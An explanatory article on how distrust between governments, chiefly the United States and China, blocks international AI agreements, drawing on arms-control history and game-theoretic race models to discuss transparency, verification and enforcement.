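# Why distrust between governments blocks international AI agreements on transparency and enforcement

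## What an AI agreement would ask of governments

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise between two governments (bilateral) or more (multilateral) about how they, their armed forces or the companies on their territory will build and use AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and since 2023 they have also sought rules for advanced AI more generally. Most of the results are voluntary, and no agreement allows one great power to check another's AI work or punish it for breaking its word. A common explanation is distrust. On this account, governments might accept limits if they believed their rivals would keep to the same limits, but they do not believe this, they will not open their laboratories and data centers to outside checks, and no higher authority can enforce a promise between them. A competing explanation is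 that the leading governments do not want limits.

How much either explanation accounts for depends partly on what an agreement requires. A government gives up far more by letting foreign inspectors into a data center than by endorsing a principle.

### Frontier AI, compute and the two countries that matter most

Many recent proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on text, images and other data, and adjusting the model as they go. "Compute" means both these calculations, counted in arithmetic operations, and the chips that perform them. Running a finished model for users also takes compute.

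The amount of computation used in training equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI data centers, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that, 30,000 chips need about 96 days to carry out 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, uses a similar scale, defining "large-scale" use of compute as thousands of AI chips running for several months. A project of that size needs buildings, electricity and specialized hardware, all of which a government can find and regulate more easily than software.

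Few organizations can pay to develop frontier AI. The main ones are American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The US and Chinese governments therefore have legal authority over most of the developers whose conduct an agreement would have to change. If either government stayed out, the agreement would fail to cover many of those developers.

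The United States and China are also each other's chief competitor. The agenda for their AI talks planned for September 2026 was to include both the risks of their frontier models and the tensions of the race between them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The United States restricts the chips that China may buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 is the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers under license, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to data centers in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power.

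Autonomous weapons are a partly separate matter. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the UN definition of them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone can do that without a frontier model on board, so many more countries could build one. The talks on such weapons involve 128 states.

### Four levels of commitment

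The least demanding agreement governments can make is on a shared principle, a common aim or standard that each interprets for itself. According to Bessent, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. In a single sentence, he described both human involvement in "any military decisions" and a bar on autonomy for "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. The principle also leaves open how much involvement is enough, since an officer who approves a hundred targets at a time and one who studies each strike could both claim to be involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says in its headline that neither side has explained how the commitment will work.

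A duty to disclose is more demanding, because an outsider can at least notice when a government stays silent. A treaty might, for example, require every party to notify the others within 72 hours if an AI system broke out of a test environment and attacked computers elsewhere. The parties could still build whatever they liked, but they would have to admit embarrassing failures and perhaps reveal something about their systems in doing so.

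The United States and China have stopped a little short of this. In September 2026 both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), a brief notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions the channel but no obligation to use it. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a modest arrangement that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities.

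A limit is an agreement not to build or use something, or to do so only under stated conditions. One example would be the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants. A government that accepts a limit gives up a capability its generals may value, with only the other side's word that it will do the same.

The most demanding commitment is a limit backed by inspection and penalties, which no AI agreement between governments has come close to. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test future frontier models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to fix any unmanageable risk before releasing them on a large scale. To enforce this rule, the parties would add outside inspectors to confirm that the released model is the one that was tested, and agree on a penalty, such as the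 loss of chip imports, for a government that let its companies skip the tests.

### Binding promises, signatures and ratification

A binding agreement creates duties under international law, while a non-binding agreement is a political promise. A government that breaks such a promise may lose standing or provoke retaliation, but it has not violated a treaty. Whether an agreement is binding does not determine which of the four levels it falls under. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, drawn up by the Council of Europe (a human rights organization separate from the European Union), is binding, but it consists largely of principles and leaves out national defense. It asks parties to report on how they carry it out but does not provide for inspections. Conversely, two presidents could agree to a precise numerical limit that had no legal force.

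Negotiators may even settle what a text says before deciding whether it will be binding. The autonomous weapons talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose five protocols each regulate one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the CCW's members gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument. JURIST reported that they put off deciding until after the drafting whether it would become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

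When a government signs a treaty that is meant to bind, it declares that it intends to join and, under the general law of treaties, takes on a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It consents to be bound only when it ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament has approved. In the United States, a formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president can sign one that never binds the country.

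Multilateral treaties also commonly require a minimum number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have signed it. It takes effect only three months after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many governments have accepted a legal duty.

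### Telling, checking and making a breach costly

Proposals for AI treaties often group together transparency, verification and enforcement, which are different tasks. Suppose two governments promise each other that no developer on their territory will train a model with more than 10^26 operations without running agreed safety tests at set points during training.

Transparency means that governments tell each other about AI development. For example, one government might tell another that a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, name the data center and dates, and later share the test results. This is useful even between rivals because it replaces rumor with a definite statement, though that statement may be false or incomplete.

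Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a promise is being kept. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking what a party has declared and looking for what it has not. In the example, an inspector would first need to confirm that the run produced the model as described, because a company could report 0.9 × 10^26 operations and use three times as many. The inspector would also have to confirm that the test results are genuine and belong to that model, not to a weaker copy. To find undeclared work, the inspector would need to check whether the known data centers can account for all their chip time and whether there are other data centers that nobody has mentioned. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, so a single unexplained month at one big site could hide a breach.

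Enforcement means penalties that leave a government worse off for breaking the agreement than for keeping it. The injured government might impose them itself, without a court or police force, by cutting off chip exports, imposing sanctions, or declaring itself free of the promise and starting its own untested training run. But if an untested model gave a country a decisive military lead, that country might accept a few years of lost trade in exchange.

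Checking compliance and punishing violations can overlap in practice. A party that turns inspectors away may not have trained a forbidden model, but Baker and colleagues point out that others could presume the worst, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. Some monitoring technology could also be used to enforce the rules. They suggest that several parties should have to approve any such enforcement action, so that no single government controls the technology.

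A promise can pass all these tests without making anyone safer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the safety benefit of a ceiling on operations, or of a maximum score on a risk test, is a separate question. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, every government could honor the 10^26 threshold while the danger grew.

### The main attempts, 2014 to November 2026

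The record starts with a four-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2014, described in *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Five years later the same talks produced eleven guiding principles, listed in UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. Later efforts included summits, UN resolutions, a European treaty and meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. None of them has set a new limit with agreed terms on what states may build or use, and only the European treaty requires disclosure.

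| Date | Attempt | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | First UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons | None; discussion |
| 2019 | CCW states adopt eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons | Shared principle |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Shared principle |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Shared principle |
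| May 2024 | Seoul summit declaration, with separate safety pledges by companies | Shared principle; voluntary disclosure by companies |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention opens for signature | Shared principles in binding form, with a duty to report |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Shared principle |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Shared principle |
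| August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | None; advice and discussion |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Shared principle |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open an AI dialogue | None; discussion |
| September 5, 2026 | Nearly 130 countries agree on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons | None; groundwork for a possible treaty |
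| September 26, 2026 | United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Confidence-building measure, short of a duty to disclose |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Shared principle |
| November 21, 2026 | CCW states order the drafting of an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 | None yet; drafting mandate |

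## How distrust can stop a deal that both sides want

Two governments can fail to reach an agreement even when both would prefer that nobody train dangerous AI models without testing them. Each has to choose without being sure what the other will do, and each fears holding back while the other presses ahead.

### What trust means

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, defines trust narrowly as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as the belief that it would rather exploit that cooperation (quoted on the website E-IR). A government therefore trusts a rival over AI if it thinks the rival would rather keep a shared limit than break it and gain a lead, and it can be more or less sure of this.

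Two hostile governments could still trust each other in this sense if each concluded that the other fears an uncontrolled AI more than it wants to win. Trust also differs from predictability, since a government can be sure that its rival will cheat.

Confidence gained by checking is different from trust. If inspectors watched every large data center in a country, foreign governments might be confident that nobody there was breaking the rules, but they would still know little about what would happen after the inspectors left.

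A government that sincerely prefers a joint limit might still break it because it expects the other side to do so. Suppose Washington is 80 percent sure that Beijing would rather keep a limit, but thinks a government with that preference would risk complying only three times in four. If a government without that preference would never comply, Washington should put the chance that Beijing complies at 60 percent.

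### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states have to protect themselves because there is no authority above them. Many of the ways they do so make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. A large AI data center could raise the same problem, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether its owner means to defend computer networks or attack them.

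Jervis illustrates the effect on cooperation with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so the only reason to desert is the fear that someone else will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the hunters can solve it by reassuring one another. Reassurance would not solve a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. Both players would be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and so would cheat even a completely trusted partner.

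Jervis argues that governments find it harder to cooperate than the hunters do, partly because leaders cannot bind their successors. He thinks fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable one has to act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. American officials disagreed about how vulnerable the United States was when they debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the program thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic. Much of the disagreement about AI is likewise about whether coming second would be a setback or a disaster.

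### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They show how much one government values each possible outcome of a deal to restrain AI development, and its rival values the outcomes the same way.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the government's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the probability at 60 percent will therefore race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. It has a trust deficit, meaning that it trusts its rival too little to accept an agreement it would otherwise want.

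Now suppose that each side has a 0.8 chance of catching the other's cheating in time, after which both race and get 2. Cheating on an honest rival is now worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, down from 3. An honest government with a cheating rival can expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, up from 0. Restraint is the better choice when 4p + 1.6(1 − p) ≥ 2.2p + 2(1 − p), so the threshold falls to about 0.18. A government could therefore do better by signing even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat.

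Most of that fall comes from reducing the victim's loss. If detection only reduced the cheat's reward, p would still have to reach about 0.53, but if it only reduced the victim's loss, 0.29 would be enough. This fits Jervis's emphasis on the fear of exploitation. Detection must also come in time, because the victim still gets a payoff of 0 if the news arrives after the rival has gained a decisive lead.

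Raising the reward for racing alone from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Without detection, p would have to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so no level of trust is enough. With a 0.8 chance of detection, cheating on an honest rival is worth 2.6 and the threshold for p is about 0.22, so detection can make a deal possible when trust alone could not. But if the chance of detection were below one in three, cheating on an honest rival would still be worth more than keeping the deal. The example also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, and whatever a government gives up by letting others check.

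### The argument from distrust

The claim that distrust blocks binding limits on AI has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Restraint is costly to a government if its rivals do not match it.
2. Governments do not believe their rivals' promises of restraint.
3. They therefore need evidence that their rivals are complying.
4. That evidence is either unobtainable or too revealing for the party that has to supply it.
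5. Even a proven breach would go unpunished.
6. Therefore governments do not make binding agreements to limit AI.

The argument also assumes that governments would accept limits if they were sure that others would comply, which the competing explanation denies.

### When restraint pays without a partner

A country can sometimes benefit from restricting its own AI developers even if other countries don't follow. For example, a rule that makes developers contain a model during testing protects the country where the test takes place. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for the United States or China to pass anything similar. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes the act as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety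 test results with the federal government (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). A government can also reverse such measures on its own, as the United States did when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Testing and reporting take some time and money, but unlike a moratorium, they do not require a country to stop building better models. Roussel and colleagues examine a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant work. They quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that an American ban would hand China an enormous advantage. But they conclude that a pause can serve a state's self-interest, in some cases even if its rival keeps racing.

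In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If the winner of the race did not pause, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. The crucial quantity is the cost of that catastrophe, relative to a safe victory worth 1. Take two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and the higher of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates. The equations then give these results:

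- If the catastrophe costs less than about 0.76, both states race.
- If it costs between about 0.76 and 2.2, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- If it costs more than about 2.2, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Distrust can prevent a pause only in the middle range. At the lower level of uncertainty, extra speed has more effect on who wins, so that range runs from about 1.6 to 8.9.

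The middle range also disappears if one state is far enough ahead. Racing raises a state's capability by 0.15 on the model's scale. If one state leads by 0.2 and uncertainty is at the higher level, the leader pauses and the other state races when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 0.7 and 1.6. If the harm is greater, both pause, and if it is smaller, both race. More trust would not change any of these outcomes, so in this model distrust matters most between close rivals.

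Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people see the danger as growing. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits, new safety institutes and Biden's order. It shows that concern has spread, but not that any government is now more worried about a catastrophe than about falling behind. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

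### Which game are governments playing?

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, derive a simple dividing line between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Two countries choose between careful and hurried development. If either hurries, both bear an expected cost, c. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B, and a careful country has a probability x of beating a hurried one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

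(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country beats a hurried one a quarter of the time. Hurrying against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to three quarters, which adds 0.25 × 8 = 2 to its expected reward. If the shared loss from hurrying is below 2, each country hurries whatever it believes about the other. If the loss is above 2, both can stay careful as long as each expects the other to.

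Repeated dealings often help rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. The race to build AGI weakens this threat, because the race ends when somebody succeeds and there is no next round. In the multi-round version of the RAND model, cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings better returns in the meantime. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

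*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on the probability of a disaster that ends human control. A 10 percent chance is enough to make it an assurance game if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent chance is enough if disaster is 99 times as bad. The post concludes that an agreement is then feasible in game-theoretic terms, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

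Governments need the most trust when the risk of disaster is just high enough to make them want an agreement. Assume the ratio is still nine to one and that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, restraint is worthwhile only for a government that is certain its rival will also hold back. At a 20 percent risk, the government needs to believe only that its rival is about 44 percent likely to do so. Governments that see the danger as modest may therefore want an agreement in principle but still need almost perfect trust to sign it.

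Some disagreements between these models come from different assumptions about what governments want. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states put survival first, and conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. On this measure, a state that slows down alone always loses security, because the formula leaves out disasters that would hurt both states. If the multiple is 1, two equal states that slow down together gain no security either. A government that measured its security this way would have little reason to want a limit, however much it trusted the other side.

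### Do governments believe each other?

Observers in both the United States and China describe deep mutual suspicion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes of a "trust deficit" over AI (Xiao, 2026, *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*). According to Xiao, Washington increasingly treats Chinese AI as a strategic challenge, and many in China believe that American talk of security hides an effort to hold their country back. Wagman, at Harvard, describes the same distrust in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman argues that either government would have every reason to defect if it restrained its own developers while believing that the other's were advancing in secret.

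These are informed opinions, not records of what either government privately believes. They also mix distrust with rivalry. Xiao writes that each side first asks whether a proposal would give the other an advantage. A government might reject a proposal for that reason even if it expected the other side to comply fully, and in Kydd's terms that would not be mistrust.

Xiao also says that Western security policy often treats trust as something that rules and transparency can build, while Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats it as a condition for cooperating at all. If that generalization is right, an American offer of mutual inspection as a first step toward trust could look premature in Beijing. Still, Xiao and Wagman favor limited cooperation even without much trust. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research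 that AI does by itself, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear.

A government may therefore sign a deal even when it expects its rival to break it. In the worked example, a government that thought its rival had only a one-in-five chance of complying would still sign if it had a good chance of catching a breach in time. Some deals may also need little outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold because each side does better by keeping it.

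### When knowing more about a rival increases the danger

Formal models of AI races suggest that more information about rivals does not always help governments that cannot rely on promises. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams that differ in their ability to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

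Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.5. A team with a hostility of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, and a team with a hostility of 0.5 considers it half as good as its own success.

| Hostility | Neither team's capability known to anyone | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
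| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. When both capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones. At full hostility, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 cuts its safety level to 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. At lower hostility, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the second row of the table shows. Adding competitors can also increase the risk. Under complete ignorance, it rises from 25 percent with two fully hostile teams to 70 percent with five.

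Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive if small advantages make victory much more likely. When a race is not very decisive, letting both sides see each other's capabilities reduces the risk, since a state that learns it is far behind or far ahead has less reason to skimp on safety. When a race is highly decisive, openness can increase the risk by revealing that the two sides are close. For one set of values they plot, openness starts to increase the risk at the level of decisiveness where a net advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. In their model, the risk is never higher when neither side knows any capability, including its own, than when each side knows only its own.

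Two Cold War cases suggest that a government may race harder when it overestimates a rival, or when it learns that the rival is slightly ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force overestimated the Soviet arsenal, and the United States hurried to build its own. This case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the buildup continued after the Americans learned in 1961 that they had about 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. In the second case, Washington sped up its satellite program after the 1957 launch of Sputnik gave it accurate evidence that the Soviets were slightly ahead.

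The games with human players described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) point to another danger of secrecy. Players often stole AI models or research secrets from one another, and the victims frequently found out only near the end of the game, when it was too late to protect their lead. The paper recommends rules that would give at least government officials a clearer view of AI development. The formal models simplify the politics. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes two identical players, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be in the race.

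The formal results concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities. A government deciding whether to keep to a limit also needs to know whether its rival is complying, and evidence of compliance can reassure it even in a close race. But the same inspection may reveal both compliance and capabilities. An inspector who counts chips to rule out a forbidden training run also learns how large a run the rival could soon start. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that hiding capabilities can make it harder to build trust, and so harder to reach an agreement to end the race.

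## Transparency: what governments would have to reveal

The information a government reveals to prove it is keeping an AI agreement may also help a rival overtake it, steal from it or attack it, depending on what the agreement requires.

### From safety policies to model weights

A transparency duty could cover at least eight kinds of information. The table lists them roughly from the least sensitive to the most.

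| Information | What it tells other governments | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Which risks a developer watches for and what it promises to do about them | Very little; many companies already publish them |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, when and how badly | Weaknesses to exploit before the developer repairs them |
| Test results | What a model can do, for example in hacking or biology | An estimate of how far ahead or behind it is |
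| Data center locations | Where large-scale training could take place | Targets for spying, sabotage or, in a war, missiles |
| Chip counts | How large a training run a country could start, and how soon | A measure of the country's spare capacity and of how well export controls are working |
| Training records | What the chips did, for how long and with what data | Part of the recipe, including failed experiments it need not repeat |
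| Algorithms | How a developer gets more ability out of the same chips | Methods it can use on its own hardware |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | A working copy, without the cost of training |

The order is debatable in places. Satellites can spot a very large data center, so a government reveals less by admitting where it stands than by handing over its floor plan. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but a stolen algorithm may be worth more in the long run because it also improves the thief's next model. Weights are also easy to carry away. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

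The least sensitive items are also the least useful for checking a limit. A government could publish a safety policy and still allow a forbidden training run. Inspectors could use chip counts to estimate the most its developers could train, and training records to see what they did train. Confirming that a company released the same model it tested might require some access to the weights. What a government is willing to reveal also depends on who would see it. American officials, who accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, would rather show training records to a neutral inspector than to a Chinese one.

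### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who can see whether a state is arming will usually also see other things, such as how to attack a base or how weak the army is. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side in. With enough access, the other side would notice any cheating at once and would not need to trust anyone. A workable deal must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

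An example with invented numbers shows how a deal can fail on this point. Suppose one government would have to open its data centers and values a limit on AI training at 2 units. Its rival will sign only if inspectors would catch at least 75 percent of breaches. Negotiators can choose from three packages of access.

| Access | Breaches detected | Cost of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.2 | The rival refuses |
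| Medium | 60% | 0.8 | The rival refuses |
| High | 90% | 2.5 | The inspected government refuses |

Both governments want the limit, but no package satisfies them both. A new method that caught 80 percent of breaches, with a loss from exposure of 0.8, would make the deal acceptable to both and leave the inspected government 1.2 better off. A compromise between medium and high access might also work. If the loss rose steadily with detection, 75 percent detection would mean a loss of 1.65, which is still less than the deal is worth. But intermediate access is not always available, since an inspector either enters a server hall or stays outside.

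How much detection a deal needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if one ignores the discount that states apply to later gains, a state keeps its word when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that a cheat would lose, G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the program. If S is 2, λ is 0.2, G is 9 and k is 0.2, the right-hand side equals 1.6 and τ must be at least 75 percent, as in the example. If λ were halved to 0.1, τ would need to be only 28 percent, and the medium package would be enough. If G were 10 instead, τ would need to be 87.5 percent, which even the new method would not reach.

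Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs to build weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and keeping Saddam alive. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Washington took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

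Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could count them in the shipyards. They reached no such agreement on armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level." If France had found this out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

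The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how changing the verification method can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. Later they asked for access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but judged the remaining risk tolerable. A comparable check for AI would confirm how a data center had used its chips without exposing any code.

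The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which makes them important cases but does not mean that the trade-off caused 40 percent of failures. The evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors is strong. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended and the US government wanted to remove the regime.

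A government might refuse a ceiling on AI training even if inspections revealed nothing beyond whether it was complying, because its companies would lose products and profits. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, states would always make a deal, because arming is purely an expense that both sides would like to avoid, though they acknowledge that their model leaves out deals that restrict valuable civilian activity. The powers of the 1920s, for instance, could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but their economies would have suffered.

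The paper suggests three ways to ease the trade-off. States can use a neutral inspector who reports only whether a party is complying, although Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt that the inspector will stay neutral. They can get better at observing each other from outside, as they did with spy satellites in the Cold War. Open societies should also find it easier to make deals with one another, because outsiders already know so much about them. Openness on only one side creates an imbalance. The United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union, so it pressed for inspections while Moscow resisted them.

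### When civilian and military technology look alike

Almost any technology has both civilian and military uses, but some are much harder to control than others. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, attributes the difference to two characteristics. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much else the inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, so they counted 29 episodes.

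| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with varied methods of checking | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

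Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone." Space technology moved into it during the 1970s. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and in 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. Then engineers built spacecraft that could maneuver and dock, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also wreck one. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said they would never use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. By then both countries also used satellites for ordinary military operations, so inspections would have revealed far more. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s.

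Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too, and expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges." The difference between a military system and a civilian one is likely to be in the code, and states will not show each other code that many of their weapons and products share. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what countries do with AI instead of what they possess, although others can then respond only after the damage is done.

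This forecast is an extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons and so had nothing quite like AI in their data. They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, but the test is lenient in places. For technologies with few uses that are hard to tell apart, the theory predicts only "modest" prospects, so the nuclear treaty with inspections and the failed missile talks of 1964 both count as support.

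The verdict may also depend on what an agreement limits. To enforce a ban on AI for choosing military targets, inspectors would have to work out what a piece of software is for. They could enforce a ceiling on all large training runs without knowing this, because the ceiling would apply to a chatbot and a weapon alike. The data centers needed for such runs are large and, for now, few. But they also serve banks, hospitals and perhaps armed forces, so inspectors could still learn a great deal about matters outside the agreement. Under Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, a training ceiling would therefore be closer to limits on warships than to limits on cyber weapons.

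### The biological weapons protocol

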